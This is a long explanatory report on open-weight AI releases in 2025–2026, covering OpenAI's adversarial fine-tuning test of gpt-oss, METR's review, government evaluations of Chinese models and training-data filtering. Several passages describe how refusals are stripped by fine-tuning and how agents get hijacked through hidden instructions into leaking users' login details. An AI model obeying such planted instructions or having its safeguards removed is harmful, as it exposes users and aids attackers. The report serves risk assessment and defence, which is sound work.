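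There is good evidence for the narrower claim that withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers little, since several open models were already close to it in capability. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have withheld the model after a worse result, since the company designed the test, ran it and judged the outcome.

### An illustration: how small steps add up

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could bring the field to High or Critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements". The example below uses invented numbers to show how this could happen.

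Suppose that 1,000 novices attempt a difficult but harmless laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a weapon. Twenty succeed with the tools of 2021, and 40 succeed with the best open-weight model now available. Every developer follows a rule that allows it to release a new open model if the model raises the number of successes by no more than 10% over the best open model already released. Each new model raises the number by the full 10%.

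| Release | Novices who succeed | Added by this release | Compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 40 | – | 2 times as many |
| 1st | 44 | 4 | 2.2 times |
| 5th | 64 | 6 | 3.2 times |
| 10th | 104 | 9 | 5.2 times |
| 20th | 269 | 24 | 13.5 times |

If ten companies each release two models in a year, the number of successful novices rises from 40 to 269, even though every developer has kept to the rule and can truthfully report a small marginal risk.

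If a fixed limit also barred the release of any model with which 100 or more novices succeed, whatever else is available, it would stop the tenth release. But 94 novices could already succeed with the ninth model, and nobody could take it back. A fixed limit therefore has to be well below the level that society could not tolerate.

Small changes are hard to measure, which makes the problem worse. A study would need many participants to tell 44 successes in 1,000 from 40. The comparison with experts on TroubleshootingBench used 52 questions, so each question was worth almost two percentage points, and some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several points wide. A developer could honestly describe each step as within the margin of error while the steps added up to a large change.

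OpenAI's definition of High in biology works like the fixed limit, because the comparison is always with 2021. But the framework makes an exception if another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk", and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. OpenAI did not need the exception for gpt-oss, which it had rated below High. However, the condition about overall risk is a marginal test, so if several companies used such exceptions in turn, total risk could rise gradually, as it does in the example.

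### Models from 2025

These results describe the models of mid-2025, and the cybersecurity results have become outdated fastest. Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in that area. By August 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6-Sol as High and could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The failures of gpt-oss on five simulated networks therefore do not show what a newer open model can do.

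Wallace and colleagues had anticipated this possibility, writing that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. Developers would then need new methods to keep releasing weights safely, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks, and society would need better defences against biological and computer attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited and lists 16 unsolved problems.

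## Outside checks on gpt-oss and safety tests of later open models

OpenAI designed the worst-case test of gpt-oss and judged the result itself, but it asked outsiders to review the method first. Their advice improved the test, but OpenAI did not publish the most important number, the score at which a model would count as High. By March 2026, researchers knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test, and government institutes mostly tested later open models as released. Some developers and researchers have tried another precaution, leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

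### METR's review

OpenAI gave an early draft of its paper to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. It also shared unpublished details of the training data and held a one-hour question session with the researchers.

METR, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, later published an account of its part. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR wrote that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had asked it to remove a passage comparing the criteria for High capability in the draft and the published paper. Those criteria were the subject of METR's main complaint. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, so readers can't tell what changed.

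OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern stronger attacks or additional tests, relate to catastrophic risk, use data OpenAI could obtain, and take no more than 14 business days to carry out. The time limit, though understandable before a launch, ruled out slow experiments, such as a study of novices doing real laboratory work.

The results METR saw at this stage came from o4-mini, a hosted model on which OpenAI had tried the method. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures. In OpenAI's earlier measurements, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so METR thought this test alone might determine whether a model counted as High.

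OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' scores and reran all the models. It also gave gpt-oss extra training on laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. The extra training made the test more severe because it focused the attack on the models' weakest skill.

According to METR, OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The difference most likely comes from the urgent request for clear High criteria, which OpenAI listed as implemented and METR counted as only partially addressed.

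OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones. The three urgent ones it turned down are not on METR's list, so they must have come from SecureBio or Kang. One of them was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that it measured something the others missed. If a model has to beat the experts on every test to count as High, keeping a test that models fail makes a High rating less likely. OpenAI has not published the rule, so outsiders can't tell whether it works that way.

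### The private threshold

METR raised the missing criteria again after reading the published paper. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registering a threshold means writing down before a test what result would count, so that nobody can change it after seeing the score. But OpenAI did not say what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them, and METR had to rely on the company's statement that they existed.

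OpenAI disclosed in its model card that it used the expert baseline on TroubleshootingBench as an indicative threshold, and that every model it tested fell short. Outsiders can check that comparison, but not how many such thresholds a model must pass or how far OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may depart from them.

As a compromise, METR suggested that companies share their current thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation, and update them as new tests appeared. This seems to pose little security risk, since nobody could learn how to make a weapon from a pass mark. A company might still dislike being held to a number while the science is young, as Meta had explained in its 2025 framework.

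METR did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether releasing its weights was wise. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider people with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would mean no harm, but its model could be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested.

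### Whether other developers copied the test

In March 2026 Stephen Casper and 21 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, published *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. As far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Other companies may have run such tests privately, but outsiders can't examine them.

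Wallace and colleagues had named Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 among the open models whose developers relied on refusal rates. Meta went further in its April 2026 rules, where it promised to test hostile fine-tuning before any open release, but it did not mention such a test when it announced Muse Spark Open. Meta's and OpenAI's written rules have therefore become more alike than the evidence the two companies publish. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without reporting any results on hacking ability or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

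Cost explains only part of this. A small developer might not be able to simulate a well-funded attacker as OpenAI did, but it could afford to remove a model's refusals and add web browsing, and so learn much of what OpenAI learned about biological risk.

The lack of an agreed procedure is a better excuse. Casper and his co-authors pointed out that results vary with the training data, the settings and the kind of modification, so a model that withstands one attack may fail against another. Independent researchers have built tools for such tests, including the Safety Gap Toolkit, but none covers the full range of attacks. A company that chooses its own test could pick an attack that its model withstands.

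### What government institutes tested

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. It found that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its refusals, while the American comparison models complied with 8%.

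CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models, and some sent out users' login details in simulation.

The hijacking result is useful to a business choosing a model, because it concerns attacks on honest users. The 94% figure is less informative about the danger of open weights, because a determined attacker can remove the refusals from an American open model too. OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals when it tried. The evaluation also had a political purpose. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced it as a study of "American vs. adversary AI".

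CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later. It reported results on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. CVE-Bench uses known flaws in real software.

| Model | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss | Open | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 40.0% | 50.5% |
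| Claude Opus 4 | Hosted | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | Hosted | 73.5% | 65.6% |

These figures complicate OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI had argued that the model added little to existing open models, but based that argument on biology. In cybersecurity, it had mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model. By CAISI's figures, gpt-oss scored 14 points higher than R1-0528 on Cybench and 6 points higher on CVE-Bench, so the added risk may have been larger in hacking than in biology. Its lead over the best open model of the time may have been smaller, since CAISI's comparison leaves out the original Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

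CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. It judged the model about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw without any malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

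CAISI acknowledged that users can remove an open model's refusals, and called its safeguard results "a lower bound". It did not test a version with the refusals removed, so it left out even the easiest part of OpenAI's method. This omission probably made little difference to the hacking scores, because the model already complied with those requests. It matters more in biology, where refusals can hide a model's knowledge, as they did when the released gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon questions.

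Later that July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

The institutes used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in its own report. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target. The strongest American models reached it on about 20 tasks.

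They also tested the models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from the first foothold to the theft of data, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. These averages slightly overstate the weaker models' progress because, according to TechInformed, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A year earlier, gpt-oss had failed on all five of OpenAI's simulated networks.

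UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it initial access and directed it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting this. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real company with a competent security team would be a harder target.

The institutes published these results before Moonshot released the weights, when it could still have changed its plans. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a small selection of tests, and testers who can only send requests to a hosted model can't retrain it as an attacker would. They can retrain it once the weights are public, but then it is too late to withhold them. A worst-case test before release therefore has to be done by the developer or by outsiders who get the weights early. In the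 gpt-oss review, METR advised on the method and OpenAI did the testing.

A contributor to Just Security, a law and policy site, proposed that the US government and American developers write common testing standards for open and closed models. NIST could issue them as guidelines but could not make them binding. The standards would include resistance to jailbreaks, hijacking and hidden backdoors, and any model that met them would count as safe. For an open-weight model, passing would not be enough to show safety unless the standards also covered hostile fine-tuning, because users can remove the refusals that may have helped it pass.

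### Filtering the training data

Data filtering may offer a middle position between publishing a dangerous model and withholding it. A developer removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, then publishes the weights. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, whereas refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model and teaches it not to answer.

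The best public experiment on this idea was a collaboration between EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes open models, and UK AISI, which works mostly on risk. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models had the same design and amount of training, but some learned from filtered data.

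The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology and let through the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two. A small language model then classified each remaining document as hazardous or merely about biology. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged. This removed between 8 and 10% of the documents, many of them harmless.

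O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would get 46% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the answers side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

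The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text on the missing subject. Attackers could usually undo earlier protections, which developers add after training, within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack for more than ten times as many steps as the best of these protections. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid one of the rival methods but did not teach the filtered models the missing subject.

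This is a strong result for small models, but an attack of that size took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a few thousand more steps would cost little. O'Brien and colleagues thought finding good training material would be harder, since the WMDP questions and documents had cost more than $200,000 to produce. That expense would deter a hobbyist, but it might not deter the attacker in OpenAI's test, who could spend millions of dollars on computing alone.

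Filtering also did not stop models from answering well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard helped, but no defense they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. The researchers noted that someone who can already find the right document gains less from a model that reads it. Still, the weakness matters more for a model like gpt-oss, which OpenAI had trained to search the web.

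### Why OpenAI's filtering seemed to do nothing

Wallace and colleagues had found no clear effect from halving several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the dangerous topics, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

Simple arithmetic explains why halving might do so little. Suppose a developer drops each document with a 50% chance. A fact that appears in *n* documents disappears only if all of them are dropped, which has a probability of (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 50% for one document, about 3% for five, and about 0.1% for ten. The model will still see most facts, though less often.

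*Deep Ignorance* is also the better experiment on this question, because its models differed only in their data. But with 6.9 billion weights, they are far smaller than gpt-oss, and a larger model might piece together a missing fact from harmless sources.

Casper and his co-authors similarly concluded from the two studies that filtering can work, but that it depends on how a developer does it. They complained that companies seldom say how much they removed. Casper and Kyle O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* study, so their conclusion is not independent. But the complaint is fair, because OpenAI described its filtering in a few sentences and nobody outside the company could repeat it.

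### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied the idea to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier. Before publishing the weights, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. The company wrote that its open weights should not push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

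Moonshot measured the effect of cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by comparing the model with a similar version trained without the cuts. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

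The filtered model failed twice as often as the unfiltered one but was still more than twice as successful as the model Moonshot had released three months earlier. Hacking with open Kimi models therefore became much easier in absolute terms. The reduction from filtering looks better in marginal terms, since it moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. Moonshot's stated aim is also a marginal standard, despite the word "absolute", because the frontier moves whenever anyone releases a stronger model.

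The small effect is not surprising, because much of the skill of breaking software lies in understanding it, which a good programming model needs to do anyway. Facts about a particular virus may appear in relatively few documents and so be easier to filter out. Casper and his co-authors had listed hacking as a case where filtering might not work, because the harmful ability is closely tied to the useful one. Moonshot's comparison also does not show how much of the lost ability a hostile user could restore by fine-tuning the model on the kind of material the company removed.

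Even so, the decision was a change in Moonshot's conduct. The company had released Kimi K3 after two governments reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Three months later, it gave up some performance to make an open model less dangerous. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot still argued that open models help more organisations check and repair their own software, including old systems that few people look after. The Chinese government may also have influenced the decision, since it had proposed a week earlier to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware.

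## Which models were released and which were withheld

Moonshot weakened the hacking skills of its newest model and then published the weights. Most of the large American companies that published weights in 2025 and 2026 instead released a weaker or older model and kept their strongest one on their own servers. Google already did this before 2025, as did Elon Musk's company xAI in a somewhat different form. OpenAI, which had previously kept its leading models closed, adopted the practice in August 2025. Meta, which had previously published its leading models, did so a year later. Anthropic still published no weights, while several Chinese developers continued to publish their best models.

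In the table, a developer counts as keeping a stronger model closed only if customers could already use a better general-purpose language model from the same company when it published the open one. Models still in training don't count, because every AI company is training something stronger than what it sells, so every open release would qualify. The table leaves out most small models and updates.

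| Developer | Date | Model | Weights | Main licence limit | Stronger model kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Apr 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open | Services with over 700 million monthly users need permission | No (Behemoth was unfinished) |
| Meta | Apr 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | – | – |
| Meta | Aug 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | None (Apache 2.0) | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| Meta | Sep 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | – | – |
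| Meta | Oct 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | – | – |
| Meta | Oct 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | "Limited commercial terms" | Muse Wonder |
| OpenAI | Aug 2025 | gpt-oss | Open | None (Apache 2.0) | o3 |
| OpenAI | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Closed | – | – |
| Google | Mar 2025 | Gemma 3 | Open | List of banned uses | Gemini |
| xAI | Aug 2025 | Grok 2.5 | Open | No use in training other AI models | Grok 4 |
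| Anthropic | 2025–26 | All Claude models | Closed | – | – |
| Nvidia | Dec 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano | Open | Nvidia's own terms, which allow commercial use | None known |
| Allen Institute for AI | Nov 2025 | Olmo 3 | Open | None (Apache 2.0) | None known |
| DeepSeek | Jan 2025 | R1 | Open | None (MIT) | None known |
| DeepSeek | Apr 2026 | V4 (preview) | Open | Not confirmed | None known |
| Alibaba | Apr 2025 | Qwen3 | Open | None (Apache 2.0) | None known until September |
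| Alibaba | Sep 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed | – | – |
| Alibaba | Jul 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open | Not confirmed | None known |
| Alibaba | Nov 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed | – | – |
| Moonshot | Jul 2025 | Kimi K2 | Open | Large businesses must display its name | None known |
| Moonshot | Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Open | Large hosting companies need an agreement | None known |
| Moonshot | Oct 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Not confirmed | None known |
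| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Jul 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Open | None (MIT) | None known |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Jun 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Open | Not confirmed | None known |

### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, Scout with 109 billion weights and Maverick with 400 billion. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at each step, in this case 17 billion. Meta also announced Behemoth, with nearly two trillion weights, but said it was still in training. Meta had already used Behemoth's outputs to train Maverick, a method called distillation.

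Meta never published Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that the company had postponed it because staff doubted it was enough of an improvement. Meta didn't sell access to Behemoth either, so the model is poor evidence that Meta had begun to keep its best work private.

Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, recalls that critics widely dismissed Llama 4, and that Meta later admitted raising some of the model's published test scores with specialised versions that it had not released.

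A year later, on 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. The public could use the model only through Meta's own assistant, and a few selected partners got a private preview of an API, so Kahn judged it "even more proprietary" than the models Meta's rivals were selling. On the same day, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta thus didn't present the closure as permanent, but it gave no date for the open models.

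Meta widened access to the hosted model first. Version 1.1, released on 9 July, was the first with a generally available API (Willison, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, 2026). Version 1.2, an update aimed at programming, followed on 5 August with Meta's coding agent, Muse Code (Willison, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026).

On 10 August 2026, sixteen months after Llama 4, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion parameters, was distilled from the larger Muse Spark, and carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). It can run on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card, and is much smaller than the leading models of Meta's rivals, Reuters reported in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Meta had similarly distilled Maverick from a larger model, Behemoth. Unlike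 Behemoth, Muse Spark was finished and available to customers, and Meta chose to withhold its weights.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not decided whether to publish the model's weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2. Alexandr Wang called 1.3 competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and better than any Chinese model then available. Meta withheld the highest reasoning setting even from customers of its hosted service until it had finished additional safety tests, according to *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (Meta, 2026).

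On 12 October, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) describes them as the company's most capable models. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers could use them through Meta's API and Muse Code, and that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. On 15 October, when it already had a stronger closed model to sell, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

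Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 with additional safety training. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by the PyTorch team at Meta, explains that this training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without a hosted service's filters. Meta had promised in August to publish a version of 1.2 within weeks, and released it a little over nine weeks later.

The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them, about 5%, at each step. Meta advertised that it would run on two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, the model would need 1,632 gigabytes. The two computers have at most 1,024, or about 10 bits per weight, so the version that runs on them has to store its weights less precisely. A small company could afford this hardware, which weakens Zuckerberg's point to investors in July 2025 that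 some models had become too big for most outsiders to use.

According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, so it is less outdated than its version number makes it seem. A base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, before the developer trains it to follow instructions and carry out particular tasks. The difference between versions 1.2 and 1.3 therefore comes from later training, and a well-equipped team could try to make up some of it.

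The gap to Muse Wonder would be much harder to close because Wonder has a larger base model. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that neither had trained for. Wonder Full did better than expected, given its scores on familiar tasks and Spark's results, and Meta attributed this to the stronger base model. If Meta is right, it withheld the model whose advantages outsiders could not reproduce by fine-tuning, and released the one whose advantages they could come closest to reproducing without access to its weights.

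Neither Muse Spark 1.3 nor Muse Wonder had open weights by 10 November. On that date, LLM Reference's directory *Muse Models by AI at Meta* listed Glimmer and Spark Open as the only open-weight language models in the Muse family.

### OpenAI after gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it withheld its strongest model. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI also kept secret the training data and the methods behind its most advanced models. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a hosted-only model. Meta later did much the same with Muse Wonder, except that it launched the closed model first. In both cases, the company released a free model for developers to build on and a better one for paying customers in the same week.

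OpenAI's next open-weight release was narrower. On 29 October 2025 it published two models that sort messages according to safety rules a developer writes. For example, a website might use one to find posts that break its harassment policy, and could change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, under the same licence. They were useful, but neither was a more capable general model than gpt-oss.

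OpenAI does not seem to have released another general open-weight model since gpt-oss. Its list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026, which runs from GPT-5.6 through GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Terra, includes no open-weight model. OpenAI's Hugging Face page describes the larger gpt-oss model as its most advanced open model. The list does not cover the first half of 2026, so OpenAI could have released one then, but a successor to gpt-oss would have been hard to miss.

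By November 2026, gpt-oss was fifteen months old and OpenAI had not replaced it. This gives some support to Zuckerberg's suspicion in spring 2025 that companies newly interested in open models might only be dabbling. Altman kept his promise to release an open-weight model and had not promised a series, but an open model that isn't replaced falls further behind with each new hosted model. Meta had by then opened two models in three months, though it had also gone sixteen months without opening one in its main series.

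### Google's small models and xAI's old ones

In 2025 Google continued to release the weights of its Gemma models, as it had since February 2024, while withholding those of the stronger Gemini models it hosted. In March it released Gemma 3, whose largest version had 27 billion weights. In September it added EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-weight model that helps software search text by meaning and needs less than 200 megabytes of memory.

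Google's approach changed little in 2025. OpenAI and Meta moved towards Google's existing practice of releasing open models that are good enough to attract developers but do not replace the product that the company sells.

xAI opened models by age instead of size. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said that the company's general approach was to open the previous version once the next one was fully out. He expected Grok 3 to be stable, and Grok 2 to be open, within a few months. xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 on 23 August, about six months later. FeedBagel's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Models Under Apache 2.0 License*, a page of news summaries, describes it as xAI's best model of 2024, with about 500 gigabytes of weights. By August 2025, though, xAI was already selling Grok 4, so the open model was two generations old, not one.

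Musk then promised to open Grok 3 in about six months, or around February 2026. Whether xAI did so is unconfirmed. The company kept its first promise, somewhat late, but one release is not enough to show that it will reliably meet its schedule.

A release schedule like Musk's is a weak safety rule, although outsiders can easily check whether the company keeps to it. A model's marginal risk usually falls as it ages, because rivals publish equally good models, but its absolute risk does not. If Grok 3 could help someone make a weapon in 2025, it could still do so in 2026. A company that relied on age alone would eventually publish every model it made, including any that were too dangerous to publish.

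### Who may use the open weights

A licence can restrict who may use a model even after its weights are public. Llama 4's licence required the largest services to get permission and barred developers based in the European Union from using the models. Willison wrote in April 2025, in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, that such terms were becoming a liability for Meta because Llama now had serious competitors and the licence was just restrictive enough to make someone choose one of them.

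Meta dropped the restrictions for Glimmer but kept them for the larger model, Muse Spark Open, which it published under its own Muse Model License. Meta says the licence's "limited commercial terms" allow "many developers" to use the model for free, which implies that some cannot. PyTorch's announcement calls the model an "open source choice", but a licence that restricts some commercial users does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

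Like Meta, Mistral gave away its small model in December 2025 and put conditions on the one that large companies would be more likely to pay for. It let anyone use its 24-billion-weight coding model, Devstral Small 2, under Apache 2.0, but the free licence for the 123-billion-weight Devstral 2 excluded companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Moonshot's terms became stricter as its models improved. Its July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required businesses with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name in their products. Under the July 2026 licence for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in total over any 12 months.

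K2's threshold of $20 million a month equals $240 million a year, far higher than K3's. A hosting company with steady revenue of $2 million a month would have owed Moonshot nothing for using K2, not even an on-screen credit, but would need its permission to sell K3. Despite the new rule, Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price. He also gave the company credit for calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

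These conditions protect developers' income more than they protect the public. Someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract, and none of the revenue limits applies to a lone user. The conditions let a developer publish a strong model while keeping large competitors from selling it freely, a middle course between withholding a model and giving it away.

OpenAI released both sizes of gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. DeepSeek used the equally permissive MIT licence for R1, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, used it for the models it opened in July 2025.

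### The developers that do not fit

Four of the eleven developers in the table, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, fit the hypothesis that companies converged on opening a weaker or older model. Alibaba sometimes fits it, and the other six don't, for quite different reasons.

Anthropic published no Claude weights, not even for models it had long since replaced, so a model's age alone was not enough for the company to release it.

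Nvidia and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI published their own best general language models and are not known to have kept better ones for paying customers. Neither had a product like Claude or ChatGPT to protect, and their best models were some way behind the frontier, which made the decision easier. The largest version of the institute's Olmo 3 had only 32 billion weights, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest of a planned series of open models, had about 30 billion. The institute also published Olmo 3's training data and code, which brings the model closer to open-source AI in the strict sense than any other in the table.

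Some newer companies also publish weights. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Arcee AI, an American start-up, began releasing its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large on 27 January 2026. It lists about ten open-weight releases from various developers in January and February of that year. A hypothesis based on four large American companies leaves out most of the organisations that publish weights.

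The Chinese developers are more serious exceptions, because their models were near the frontier. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025 and of a preview of V4 in April 2026. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-4.5 and, a year later, GLM-5.2. Neither company was known to be selling a stronger model at the time of these releases.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, and published all 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July, so customers who wanted to run K3 themselves had to wait 11 days. Meta took 71 days to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and xAI took about a year to release those of Grok 2. Eleven days gives a company a little time to sell exclusive access, but the model is still new when its weights are released.

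Moonshot withheld the uncut version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, citing safety. That version was stronger in one field. The decision is closer to Meta's and OpenAI's written rules than releasing an older model would be, because Moonshot chose what to withhold based on a dangerous capability.

Chinese developers did much to determine how far open models lagged behind closed ones, so the gap did not depend only on how long the leading American companies waited to release their older models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the most capable open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier comparison, which included models from 2025, put the lag at three months. The difference is small, and neither figure shows how much of the lag came from decisions to withhold weights and how much from Chinese developers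 having fewer resources.

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model to date, which leaves open the possibility that models from other countries are more capable. In August, Reuters had named Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as the leading open-weight models.

Alibaba has changed course more than once. It released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in April 2025 but kept the larger Qwen3-Max closed that September, as Google does with Gemini. It continued to release other models' weights, including those of Qwen 3.5 in February 2026. On 19 July 2026, three days after Moonshot launched K3, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. If Reuters was right to count Qwen3.8-Max as open-weight, Alibaba had opened a model of a class it usually keeps closed.

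Alibaba did not release the weights of its next model, Qwen4-Max, which it launched in November 2026 and said could rival the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, Bloomberg reported. That put Alibaba back among the companies that release the weights of some models but only sell access to their best, and made it the clearest Chinese example of the practice. This may not be a lasting policy, since Alibaba could still publish the weights later, as Meta and xAI both did months after a model first went on sale.

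## Whether competition explains the changes

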